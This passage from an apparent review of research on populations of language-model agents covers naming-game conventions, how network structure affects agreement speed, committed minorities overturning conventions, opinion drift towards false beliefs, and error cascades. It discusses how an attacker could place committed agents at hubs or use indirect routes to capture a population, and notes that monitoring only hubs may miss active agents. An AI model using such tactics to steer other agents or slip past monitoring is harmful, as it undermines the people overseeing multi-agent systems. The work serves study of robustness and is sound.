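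If every agent always reads the same number of messages, even on a busy day, a single response curve can describe them all, and a designer needs to measure it only for that number of messages. This advantage of fixed-count neighbourhoods is separate from any effect on cohesion. The response may also depend on whether the harness shows the number of supporters, the percentage or neither.

Links in Baumann and Starnini's networks were mutual, so a hub had as many sources as readers. In software the two numbers are often very different. An agent that has 150 readers but reads only six others would respond like an agent with six contacts. It would need a larger fraction of its sources to support a post before passing it on, but would then reach as many agents as any other hub.

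## How network structure changes the conventions agents settle on

Conformity experiments usually show each agent a tally of what the others have chosen. Many shared habits spread without one, through repeated meetings between pairs of agents. A *convention* is a practice that works because everyone follows it, even though another would have worked as well. File-naming schemes and technical terms are examples. Baronchelli (2026) reports in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that AI agents in a simulation called Emergence World came to call independent reviewers "cold hands".

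The network determines which agents meet. In experiments with language models, this strongly affects how long agents take to agree on a convention and how easily a minority can overturn it, but seldom which convention wins.

### The naming game

Researchers study conventions with the *naming game*, in which agents try to match each other's words. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) describes the classic version, in which each agent keeps a list of words. One agent says a random word from its list to a partner. If the partner also has that word, both delete all their other words. If not, the partner adds it. In 2015, Baronchelli and Damon Centola had pairs of people play a similar game, in which they named a face and earned a reward if they chose the same name. One name took over when anyone could be paired with anyone, but local names could persist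 in more constrained networks.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the game for language models. It works as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, the permitted words in random order and a record of its last five meetings, with its own word, its partner's word and the points it scored.
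3. Both agents choose a word at the same time. They each gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't.
4. The program adds the meeting to both agents' records and drops the oldest entry if there are more than five.

The prompt doesn't mention a wider group or identify the partner, and it rewards only matching in the current meeting.

Ashery and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.1 70B chose the letter Q or M after various short histories. With those probabilities, we can follow a group of four by hand. Suppose that A happens to start with Q and the others with M, and that each agent then makes its more probable choice:

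| Meeting | First agent's choice | Second agent's choice | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | Q | M | Mismatch |
| C and D | M | M | Match |
| A and C | A switches to M (95%) | C keeps M (99%) | Match |
| B and D | B switches to Q (99.5%) | D keeps M (99%) | Mismatch |
| B and C | B switches to M (85%) | C keeps M (99.9%) | Match |
| A and D | A keeps M (nearly 100%) | D switches to Q (84%) | Mismatch |

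After a mismatch, an agent usually adopts its partner's word, so two agents that disagree often swap words. After a match, both keep the word. D used M successfully at first, then switched to Q after one meeting with B, which switched back to M at the same time. D's possible partners now all use M, so Q is unlikely to last.

### Preferences that no single agent has

Ashery and colleagues ran the game with 24 agents and ten letters. All four models they tested reached agreement, three of them by round 15. Llama 2, the oldest model, was the slowest. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

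Some letters won far more often than others, even with models that chose evenly among them when they had no history. Llama 3.1's choices between Q and M show how this can happen. An agent that fails with M and then with Q returns to M 85% of the time, but one that fails with Q and then with M returns to Q only 45% of the time. An agent with no preference would return to its first letter equally often in both cases. Over the eight most likely histories of two meetings, the average probability of choosing M is 56%. This preference appears only when the model has a history, so a test with an empty memory misses it.

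Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) showed in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that a small preference has more effect in a large group. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 histories, including the empty one and those shorter than five meetings. To avoid calling a model at every meeting, Flint and colleagues extracted each model's probability of choosing either word after every history and stored the results as a *policy*, which simulated agents then looked up. The results closely matched those of groups that called the models directly.

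The policies came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, which are all old models now. The prompt asked for the answer before any reasoning, so a policy represents a model's immediate choice. The eleven word pairs concerned social groups, such as "old" and "young".

Flint and colleagues found that interaction could change a preference in three ways:

- **Amplify it.** Llama agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" agreed on "Mexican" more often than their initial leaning would suggest.
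- **Create it.** GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of them favoured "African".
- **Reverse it.** Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" on their own, but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

The classic naming game reproduces only the first of these when its agents have a fixed bias. The other two depend on how a model's choice changes with its history, and they differ between models. Agents of all four models started with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but Phi-4 and QwQ groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

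Groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "African" 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and virtually always with 1,000. In a small group, luck in the first few meetings can outweigh the agents' slight preference for one word. If agents choose their first word by a fair coin toss, the share choosing either word typically differs from 50% by 16 percentage points in a group of ten, but by only half a point in a group of 10,000. In large enough groups, the preferred word therefore wins almost every time. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

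NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen that includes one of the paper's authors, says that groups doing the same task can reach opposite outcomes purely because one is bigger. The reversal between "straight" and "gay" is an example, but in most cases a larger group made the same outcome more certain. The paper calls these effects "collective misalignment", meaning a mismatch between the group's choice and its members' own preferences, not a conflict with human values.

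Flint and colleagues also tested a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Preferences still emerged and strengthened with group size, though reversal remains to be tested. The size effect is therefore less likely to come only from reducing conversation to one word.

### What a network does to the speed of agreement

All these groups were well-mixed. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, put the same stored policies and word pairs on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. They compared four arrangements, which had these numbers of links in populations of 10,000:

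| Network | Links per agent |
| --- | --- |
| Well-mixed | Everyone else |
| Uneven, with hubs | 4 to 100, average 8.6 |
| Nearly even | 4 or 5 for most agents, average 4.8 |
| Even | Exactly 4 |

Apart from these numbers, the links were random. In the main simulations, the program chose a link at random and the two agents it connected played. Each round had as many meetings as there were agents. The population counted as having agreed when more than 98% of recent meetings produced a match.

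GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ agents all settled on a convention fastest in the well-mixed population, followed by the uneven, nearly even and even networks. QwQ populations of 10,000 took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long on the even network as in the well-mixed population, depending on the words. With 16 random links per agent, they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256, at most 1.05 times. Most of the benefit of full mixing therefore comes from the first dozen or so extra links, much as six random partners removed most of the disagreement among averaging agents.

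Having few links slows agreement because agents keep meeting the same partners. Passaro and colleagues showed this with a control in which they reshuffled all the links before every meeting, so each agent kept its number of links but had no lasting neighbours. On the even network, an agent with four reshuffled links meets a random member of the population each time, just as it would if linked to everyone, so the small number of links cannot by itself cause the slowdown.

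Reshuffling also sped up agreement on the uneven network, typically by 14%, and by 45% in the ten slowest cases. With fixed links, neighbours can agree on a word that conflicts with the rest of the population and keep reinforcing it among themselves.

Hubs, the best-connected 2.5% of agents on the uneven network, reached agreement only a little earlier than other agents. They had about 55 links each, so they took part in about 12.6 times as many meetings as agents with four or five links. If an agent's success depended only on its own experience, hubs would have reached a given success rate 12.6 times as fast. They typically reached it only about 1.5 times as fast. A hub can't match its partners reliably until they have started to agree with one another, however many of them it meets.

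Denser networks agreed faster in three of the four models, but not in Llama. For three word pairs, Llama's speed ranking was the exact reverse, with the even network fastest and the well-mixed population slowest. For three other pairs, the network made no clear difference.

### Which word wins, and whether any word does

Passaro and colleagues tested 44 combinations of model and word pair. In 42 of them, every run reached agreement on every network, and in 40 of those 42, the same word won most runs regardless of the network or population size. Each agent chooses a word based on its last five meetings, and the network affects which partners it meets but not how the model responds to those meetings.

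Both exceptions came from GPT-4o. In the first, well-mixed populations of 1,000 agents chose "she" over "he" in 95% of runs, and larger ones always did. On the even network, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. Chance would have mattered less as the population grew, so the network must have caused this reversal. The second exception was "tall", which almost always won in well-mixed populations but nearly always lost to "short" on the even network.

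In the remaining two combinations, Llama agents chose between "young" and "old" or between "more" and "less". Large well-mixed populations never settled on one word from either pair. Flint and colleagues had explained why by calculating what happens to a very large population close to full agreement. With "more" and "less", a few agents using the other word are enough to draw the population away from agreement on either word. With "young" and "old", agreement on one word is unstable in the same way, and agreement on the other is on the borderline between stable and unstable.

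Networks rescued "young" and "old". This is the share of runs that reached agreement:

| Network | 1,000 agents | 5,000 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well-mixed | 0% | 0% |
| Uneven, with hubs | 7% | 0% |
| Nearly even | 100% | 100% |
| Even | 100% | 100% |

On the even network, agreement took about 64 rounds with 1,000 agents and 79 with 100,000, so a larger population made agreement only slightly harder. "More" and "less" remained deadlocked in all runs except 10% of those with 1,000 agents on the even network.

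This rescue could have come from the small number of links or from having lasting neighbours. As a control, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links on the even and nearly even networks, keeping the policy and each agent's number of links the same. No run reached agreement on either pair at any size. Lasting neighbourhoods are therefore necessary for the rescue, although they slow agreement in most other cases.

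A well-mixed group of 100 Llama agents took an average of 187 rounds to agree on "young" or "old", and a group of 200 took 2,160. When each agent had only four links, the two groups took 38 and 51 rounds. Passaro and colleagues don't trace how neighbourhoods produce agreement, but their results for small groups suggest an explanation. An agent's short memory holds only meetings with its four lasting neighbours, so a neighbourhood may behave like a small group that can agree by chance and then win over the agents next to it. A hub with up to 100 partners has a more varied history, which may be why the uneven network did not help.

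### Where committed agents have the most effect

In the naming game, committed agents can overturn an established convention once they make up about 10% of a well-mixed population. Experiments with people put this threshold at about 25%. Among the four language models Ashery and colleagues tested, it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which word the group already used.

Passaro and colleagues measured the critical mass, the smallest share of committed agents that changed the population's word in at least half the runs, on networks of 10,000 agents. The ordinary agents began with memories full of agreement on one of two words, and the committed agents always used the other. The committed agents stayed throughout, so these runs do not show whether the change would last without them, as it sometimes did in the study by De Marzo and colleagues.

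Position made a large difference. The median critical mass over all models, word pairs and directions was:

| Position of the committed agents | Uneven network | Nearly even network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents with the most links | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 34.9% | 15.4% |

On the uneven network, an attacker would need about 260 hubs, 1,600 random agents or 3,500 agents with few links. Hubs never required more committed agents than random positions, and random positions never required more than poorly connected ones.

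Counting links instead of agents almost removes these differences. On the uneven network, the best-connected 2.6% of agents average around 54 links each, compared with 8.6 across the whole network, so they have about 16% of all link ends. A random 16% of agents also have about 16% of the link ends, and so do the 35% with the fewest links. On the nearly even network, the share is about 13% for all three positions. At the median, then, whether the convention falls on each network depends on the committed agents' share of the link ends, which is also the chance that an ordinary agent's partner in any meeting is committed. On the uneven network, the convention falls when that chance reaches about one in six.

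A hub's advantage in this game therefore seems to come from playing more often, not from any special authority or position. This advantage depends on every link being equally active. If a program's harness gave each agent the same number of meetings, most of the advantage should disappear. Monitoring only the agents with the most links could also miss an agent that has few links but uses them constantly.

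### Are networks easier or harder to overturn?

When committed agents were placed at random, most models' conventions were easier to overturn on sparse networks than in well-mixed populations. The table gives the median critical mass for each model. The "strong" word of a pair is the one a well-mixed population usually chooses.

| Model | Strong word, even network | Strong word, well-mixed | Weak word, even network | Weak word, well-mixed |
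| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 | 12.8% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 12.2% | 16.6% | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 42.2% | 43.5% | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.7% | 23.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Local majorities probably explain the lower figures. If 13% of agents are committed and each ordinary agent has four random neighbours, about 8% of ordinary agents have at least two committed neighbours. These agents can switch early and then help convert the agents around them, as a few Kilobots near a new site could when their messages had a short range. In a well-mixed population with the same share of committed agents, every agent meets a committed partner only 13% of the time.

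Tests on well-mixed populations can overstate how robust a networked population will be, as Passaro and colleagues warn. But the full ordering of the four networks by robustness held for only five of the eight combinations of model and direction. With a strong word, there was no consistent trend for QwQ, and the order was reversed for Llama, so sparse networks were the most robust.

The network hardly mattered for Llama's weak words because populations abandoned them so easily. In six word pairs, between one and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to displace the weak word. Populations that started in agreement on "her" or "short" abandoned those words with no committed agents. QwQ populations using one word of the pair "gay" and "straight" changed only when about 99% of agents were committed, while those using the other word changed at about 1%. Both figures were nearly the same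 on every network when the committed agents were placed at random. Differences between words and models can thus be much larger than differences between networks. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* found almost no effect of the network in another task.

With only two words available, an attacker can only replace one with the other directly. *Indirect tipping* (2026), by Flint, Aiello and others, considers larger sets of conventions, which Passaro and colleagues say can open indirect routes that change how difficult an attack is. Suppose that replacing word A with word B directly takes 40% of the population, but replacing A with C takes 10%, and replacing C with B takes another 10%. An attacker with 10% could then replace A with C, and then C with B. A high critical mass for one pair of words would therefore give little protection if a third word were available.

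### Memory and clusters

Passaro and colleagues fixed each agent's memory at five meetings and linked agents at random, which leaves few tight clusters. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, varied both memory and clustering in groups of 16 agents that made live calls to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent was linked to three others, chose from ten letters, and remembered its last two, five or ten meetings.

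Four of their eight networks had short paths and little clustering. The other four had more clustering or longer paths between agents. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call the latter "centralized", but they contained no hubs, since every agent had the same number of links. The average number of meetings before a group settled was:

| Memory | Little clustering | More clustering or longer paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
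| 2 meetings | 419 | 926 |
| 10 meetings | 615 | 190 |

Longer memory made clustered networks settle faster and the other kind settle more slowly. A network counted as settled once the number of letters in use stopped changing, even if several remained. When agents had long memories, clustered networks settled quickly because neighbours soon agreed on a letter, while different clusters kept different letters. Longer memory left more letters in use on both kinds of network, and clustered networks always kept more than the other kind.

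A designer who looked only at individual meetings could miss this. In the clustered groups with a memory of ten, 89% of the final meetings produced a match, because most links connected agents in the same cluster. Agents that connected different parts of the network had most of the mismatches. They did worse than their peers in all eight networks, and the gap was larger when they remembered five or ten meetings than when they remembered two.

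The agents mostly chose whichever letter their recent partners had used most. A longer memory therefore makes an agent inside a cluster more certain, since it sees one letter repeatedly, but preserves the conflict for an agent between two clusters, which sees both. This suggests that results from random networks, such as those of Passaro and colleagues, may understate how often local conventions survive in networks with communities. However, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's groups were small and used only one model, Gemini. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of Gemini's histories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, each chose the same letter as Gemini about 95% of the time, so the behavior is less likely to be a quirk of Gemini.

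Neither the live agents nor the stored policies could tell their partners apart, because an agent's memory recorded words but not who had used them. An agent that could recognise its partners could use different words with different neighbours, as bilingual people do. It would then have much less reason to abandon either word, so two local conventions could last indefinitely, even if agents on the border between them rarely failed to match their neighbours.

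## Evidence that the model matters more than the network

In the naming game, the network affected how quickly agents settled on a word but seldom which word they chose. *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, by Sahil Dhayalkar, goes further, concluding that the beliefs a group of language models ends up with depend on the model and the wording of messages, and hardly at all on who is linked to whom. This is the strongest case against relying on network structure, because Dhayalkar first measured how single agents change their minds and then used those measurements to simulate populations of 10,000 agents.

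### Three assumptions of averaging

Suppose one agent is 40% confident in a claim and a peer is 80% confident. If the first agent averages the two values, it must end up between 40% and 80%. If both agents average and give each other the same weight, their mean must stay at 60%. The first agent should also move by the same amount whether the peer says "80%" or "I'm certain, it's 80%", because the weight depends on the link between the agents, not on the wording.

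The first assumption guarantees that the gap between a group's most extreme members never grows. The second makes the final opinion depend on the starting ones. The third lets a designer predict the outcome from the network without knowing how the agents phrase things.

Dhayalkar tested eight small open models by giving each a chat in which it appeared to have already stated its confidence in a claim. The next message reported a peer's confidence, and the model gave an updated figure. To avoid sampling noise, the program computed this figure as the average of all possible two-digit answers, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each.

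Each model completed 8,820 exchanges, one for every combination of seven starting positions, seven peer positions, four wordings and 45 claims. In another 315 trials per model, the model was asked to reconsider without a peer. The total across eight models was 73,080 measurements. A third of the claims were true, a third were common myths, such as goldfish having a three-second memory, and a third were unsettled.

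Averaging predicts zero in every cell of this table:

| Model | Ended outside the range of the two views | Outside, and against the model's own drift | Moved away from the peer | Drift of the pair's mean, true claims | Drift, false claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68% | 38% | 22% | +0.229 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 10% | 19% | +0.100 | +0.096 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22% | 9% | 8% | +0.003 | −0.070 |
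| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 13% | 22% | +0.069 | −0.025 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34% | 8% | 13% | +0.102 | −0.015 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 5% | 24% | +0.107 | −0.040 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 4% | 14% | +0.187 | −0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 9% | 5% | +0.050 | −0.084 |

The first column overstates the failure. In a seventh of the exchanges the agent and its peer started with the same view, so even a small change took the agent outside the range. Models also change their answers when nobody has disagreed with them. The second column counts only the cases that went against this drift, and its figures are much lower for every model except the smallest. Most departures therefore look like a model returning to its own opinion, as it would without a peer.

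The third column has the same problem but no such correction. Dhayalkar calls these moves "active repulsion", but an agent that starts at 50% on the goldfish myth, hears 80% and answers 30% may have recalled that the claim is false. Whatever the reason, averaging cannot reproduce the move, because it would need a negative weight.

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) separates the two causes by comparing agents that discuss a question with agents that don't. It assigned stances to six models under matched conditions, and how far agents drifted from their stance depended on the model. Every agent heard every statement, so the experiment does not show whether a different network would have changed this result.

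### How a small drift adds up

If every round raises a group's mean confidence $m$ by a small amount $b$, then after $T$ rounds it is:

$$m(T) = \min\{1,\; m(0) + Tb\}$$

A drift of 0.02 per round would be hard to notice in one exchange, but over 30 rounds it moves a group's confidence in a claim from 0.3 to 0.9. A group that starts at 0.7 reaches 1 in 15 rounds. Both groups become nearly certain, and the starting point mainly affects how long that takes. This can happen even when the claim is false, because the calculation doesn't depend on evidence.

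The two smallest Qwen models drifted up by about the same amount on true and false claims, so they were agreeing rather than weighing evidence. The other six models drifted down on false claims, and all but Qwen2.5 3B drifted clearly up on true ones.

Drift that pulls the group a fixed fraction of the way towards some resting point each round is more plausible than constant drift. With a resting point of 0.9 and a pull of 10% a round, groups that start at 0.3 and 0.7 reach 0.87 and 0.89 after 30 rounds. The starting point again hardly matters, but the group need not end up certain. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* that adding a pull of this kind, towards an opinion that depended on the model and topic, reduced errors in predicting a group's mean opinion by up to 88%. The pattern was similar on different networks.

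Average drift can also be misleading. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B drifted slightly downwards on false claims on average, yet 83% and 88% of their simulated populations ended up believing them. The average covers all 15 myths, but the populations discussed only two. It also includes combinations of views that a group may rarely hold.

### From 12 agents to 10,000

Dhayalkar ran 640 groups of 12 live agents for eight rounds, with each agent reading one neighbour's confidence per round. The networks were a ring, a star, a small-world network (mostly local links with a few shortcuts) and one that linked every agent to every other. Changing the network moved a model's final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. Llama groups finished at 0.14 and Gemma 3 groups at 0.79. Depending on the model, the gap between the most extreme agents grew in 6%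 to 26% of rounds. It never grew when agents that followed an averaging rule ran on the same schedule.

Running 10,000 live agents would have cost too much, so Dhayalkar turned each model's measured responses into a lookup table and filled in the values between the measured points. When both averaging and the table were used to predict the live groups' next round, averaging made errors 1.3 to 4 times as large as the table's.

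The large simulations ran for 30 rounds on 27 networks, some disconnected and some dense. Dhayalkar calculated how much of the variation in final mean confidence each factor alone explained. Algebraic connectivity and the average number of links explained 0% for all eight models. The starting mean and the share of committed agents explained between almost nothing and 23%. Most of the remaining variation presumably came from the claim under discussion, which also varied between runs.

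The wording of the peer's message had a large effect. The message gave a number either plainly, with a claim of certainty, with an admission of guessing, or with neutral filler words. On identical networks with identical starting beliefs, the final means under the four wordings differed by 0.12 to 0.43 on average, depending on the model, and by up to 0.85 in a single case. Populations of Qwen2.5 3B averaged 0.61 when every message sounded unsure and 0.30 when every message sounded certain.

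For seven of the eight models, messages that sounded certain left the population less confident than plain messages did. Lower confidence could be good or bad, because these averages mix true and false claims. Message length explains little of the effect, since padding changed a model's average by at most 0.10, while certainty changed it by up to 0.33. The certain version also described the peer as someone "who seemed highly confident", a detail that a harness could add or remove.

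### What the test could not detect

The 0% result is weak evidence against network theory, because algebraic connectivity predicts how fast a group agrees, and Dhayalkar used it to predict what the group would agree on. Under DeGroot's rule with mutual, equal links, the final opinion is the average of the starting opinions on any connected network, so connectivity would explain almost none of the variation there either. The stronger evidence against the theory is that the average starting opinion explains so little, when it should explain nearly everything if no agent is committed.

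Each agent also read only one neighbour per round, so an agent with 100 links received no more information at a time than an agent with four. This design left out one of the main ways a network could matter, because the number of supporters an agent sees can strongly affect its response. Baumann and Starnini's cascades depended on the network for this reason.

The evidence for confident agreement on false claims comes from two myths, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that people use only 10% of their brains. The models had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, and Dhayalkar warns that the findings may not extend to much larger ones. Within this range, size alone does not determine whether a population believes the myths, since populations of the 7B Qwen model believed them and those of the 3B model rejected them. Each agent's belief was a single number, and the agents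 exchanged no reasons.

### When discussion improves the answers

Agents in the experiments by El and colleagues did exchange reasons, and their groups usually became more accurate. The researchers turned competition mathematics problems into questions with two possible answers. Each of the 32 agents first saw the worked solution to a different problem, which gave it a little expertise. It then answered the question without working through it.

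Under the fitted response rule, the improvement occurs because friendly neighbours with the correct answer have modestly more influence than those with the wrong one, by about 11% to 17% depending on the model.

Agents may have accepted correct answers partly because they already leaned towards them, which would make correct neighbours look more persuasive than they were. El and colleagues' rule summarised each question in only three numbers, probably too few to capture that leaning.

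The choice of questions also favoured discussion. El and colleagues kept the questions on which the agents' repeated answers varied most, because agents that always give the same answer have nothing to discuss. Their results therefore don't show whether discussion would help a group abandon a myth that most of its members firmly believe.

On political statements there was no right answer to move towards, but three of the four models still drifted:

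| Model | Groups leaning right at the start | After eight rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | Slightly lower |

Llama drifted away from one of the two answer positions regardless of content. The share favouring that position fell from 39% to 16%, although each position was correct equally often on the mathematics questions.

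The same mechanism could explain both studies' results, even though they seem to reach opposite conclusions about discussion. A small bias in each exchange adds up over many rounds, and whether the group improves depends on the direction of the bias. That direction can change for a given model. Llama 3.1 8B was among the best in Dhayalkar's test at believing true claims and rejecting false ones, but in El and colleagues' test the strong improvements came from the other three models. Neither study ran the same questions with and without reasons, which would be the obvious next step.

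### Destination and speed

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues measured groups' final opinions and how fast they reached them. Twenty agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds, and another model scored each message from −3 (against) to 3 (for).

When Yazici and colleagues sorted the groups' final opinion scores into for, neutral and against, DeGroot's rule predicted the right category 32% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Groups that started mostly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while those that started against it tended to stay against it. Groups discussing veganism showed the opposite bias.

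The network did affect how quickly disagreement shrank. In DeGroot's theory, disagreement halves every $\ln 2 / (-\ln|\lambda|)$ rounds, where $\lambda$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the averaging matrix $W$. This is 3.1 rounds when $\lambda$ is 0.8 and 13.5 when it is 0.95, and better-connected networks usually have a lower $\lambda$. The measured times closely matched the formula. However, the prompts told each agent how much weight to give its own view and its neighbours', which amounted to telling it to do something like averaging. When the prompts left out those weights, the final disagreement was twice as large.

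Adding drift to DeGroot's rule shows why the network can affect one and not the other. Let agent $i$ average its neighbours' views and then drift by $b_i$. If $\pi_i$ is its influence, the group's opinion moves each round by:

$$\sum_i \pi_i b_i$$

The agents' influences add up to 1, so if every agent has the same drift, the group drifts by that amount on any connected network. Rewiring the network redistributes influence and changes how soon the agents agree, but it doesn't change the group's drift.

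This also suggests that the network should affect where a group ends up when its agents have different drifts. Suppose one agent in a team of 1,000 has a drift of 0.06 a round and the others have none. If that agent is the hub that everyone attends to, with about a third of the influence, the group drifts by 0.02 a round, again enough to go from 0.3 to 0.9 in 30 rounds. If all agents have equal influence, it moves the group by less than 0.002 in the same time. Dhayalkar and Yazici et al. both gave every agent in a group the same model, so their experiments could not reveal this effect. A team whose coordinator runs a different model from the other agents might behave very differently from the groups they tested.

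The network should also matter more when the model has no strong preference, because there is little drift to override other influences. In the experiments by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, Gemini chose almost evenly among ten letters in 2,000 prompts with no history, and rival letters persisted in clustered networks. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed prior opinions by having five agents discuss an invented person called Noah. Weighted averaging of opinions described the discussion almost perfectly for DeepSeek V3 and well for Qwen2.5, but poorly for Mistral Large. This is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be, because He and colleagues fitted the weights to each discussion afterwards and prompted the agents to combine others' messages with their own views.

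Even when the final outcome is fixed, the network helps predict which agents change their minds and when. El and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on a square grid where all links were friendly. On mathematics questions, a rule based on each agent's neighbours predicted the next round's opinions with 95% accuracy on their balanced measure, compared with 71% for a rule based only on the group's average.

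In one example from El and colleagues, a group kept its initial majority in all four runs on a random network but switched sides in all four on a square grid. They say such reversals were uncommon. The random network also had unfriendly links and the grid had none, so the layout of the links may not have caused the difference.

In the convention experiments by Passaro and colleagues, the network changed how quickly groups agreed and how well they resisted capture far more often than it changed the winning word. This fits the same account, in which the model mostly determines which outcome a group reaches.

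### Why committed agents tipped some groups and not others

The two lines of work disagree about whether a committed minority can capture a population. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, enough committed agents could usually replace one word with another. When Dhayalkar fixed up to 10% of the agents at 0.95 confidence in the claim, the population's final mean confidence never moved by more than 0.15. But with 10% of agents fixed, the share of Qwen2.5 3B populations that reached consensus fell from 91% to 17%, and the share of Llama populations fell from 100% to zero.

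Part of this fragmentation may come from the definition of consensus, which was a standard deviation below 0.12. If 10% of agents are fixed at 0.95 and all the others agree on exactly 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.135. That run would count as a failure to agree, assuming the calculation included the committed agents. This cannot fully explain Llama's result, because its populations also failed the test on a true claim, where their confidence stayed high.

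The simplest explanation for the lack of tipping is that 10% was not enough. Many of the conventions in Passaro and colleagues' simulations also withstood 10% of randomly placed agents. Dhayalkar did not test higher shares, so there may be a tipping point just above 10%.

The number of rounds may also have mattered. In the 30 rounds of Dhayalkar's simulation, an ordinary agent reads a committed one about three times if 10% of agents are committed. Passaro and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 rounds, enough for thousands of such meetings. Longer runs would take little compute, but Dhayalkar's paper does not include any.

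The placement of committed agents is a weaker explanation. Dhayalkar varied the number of committed agents but not their positions in the network. In the naming game, committed hubs were especially effective, but randomly placed agents could also tip conventions if there were more of them.

The most important difference may be the type of choice. An agent choosing between two words has to use one of them, and once it has switched, matching with other agents that have switched gives it a reason to stay. An agent with a numerical belief can move from 0.3 to 0.5 after reading a committed peer, then drift back before it reads another. If the model pulls every group towards a single resting point, the population has no second stable position to tip into. This would be consistent with the results for the two smallest Qwen models, whose populations finished in the same place whether they started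 at 0.3 or 0.7. For five other models, the starting point still had some effect after 30 rounds, so a second stable position remains possible.

Tipping does not seem to require the memory and the reward for matching that naming-game agents also had. The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments had neither, and committed agents still tipped them. But De Marzo's agents chose between two options and saw what everyone else had chosen, while Dhayalkar's agents read one number at a time.

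No experiment has varied these features one by one, so these explanations remain untested. Replacing the numerical belief with a yes-or-no answer, while keeping the models, claims and networks the same, would show whether the type of choice is responsible. Raising the committed share to 30% or 40% would show whether Dhayalkar's populations also resist capture by larger minorities.

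## How errors spread through teams of agents

An agent with a false belief may drift back to the truth, but a false statement in shared work is harder to undo because other agents build on it. Suppose one agent in a software team wrongly writes that the customer data has moved to a new server. A second agent writes code that connects to that server, and a third writes tests for the code. The code and the tests now depend on the claim, though nobody argued for it or voted on it. This is an *error cascade*, in which one agent makes a mistake and others take it up and pass it on.

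### When a small error grows

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of a single false claim among agents much as epidemiologists model the spread of a disease. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ relies on the claim in round $t$, and let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$ and 0 otherwise. The *transmission rate* $\beta$ is the probability that an agent adopts the claim in a given round after reading one source that relies on it. The *correction rate* $\delta$ is the probability that an agent relying on the claim drops it in a given round, whether by checking it, reconsidering it or losing track of it.

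An agent avoids the claim only if none of its sources passes it on. If each source is a separate, independent risk, the probabilities of avoiding them multiply, which gives:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \left[1-s_i(t)\right]\left[1-\prod_j \left(1-\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)\right)\right]$$

The first term covers agents that already relied on the claim and have not dropped it. The second covers new adopters.

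At the start, nearly every agent is free of the claim, and two sources will hardly ever pass it to the same reader at once. The risks then simply add up, and the equation reduces to:

$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \left[(1-\delta)I + \beta A\right]\mathbf{s}(t)$$

Here $A$ is the table of all the $a_{ij}$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves each agent's value as it is.

Whether the error grows depends on the effect of applying $A$ repeatedly. Give every agent a score of 1 and, in each round, replace its score with the sum of the scores of the agents it reads. On a ring, where each agent reads two others, every score doubles each round. On a star, where a hub reads 99 other agents and each of them reads only the hub, the hub's score rises to 99 in the first round while the others stay at 1. In the second round, the others rise to 99 and the hub stays at 99. Every score has then grown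 99-fold in two rounds, an average factor of $\sqrt{99}$, or about 9.9, per round. The long-run growth factor per round is the *spectral radius* of the network, $\rho(A)$.

In each round, then, the error multiplies by about $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$. It grows if this is more than 1:

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

For 100 agents with two-way links and a correction rate of 0.3, the condition gives:

| Network | Spectral radius | Transmission rate above which errors grow | Growth per round at a transmission rate of 0.04 |
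| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring | 2 | 0.15 | 0.78 times |
| Six links each | 6 | 0.05 | 0.94 times |
| Star | About 9.9 | 0.03 | 1.10 times |
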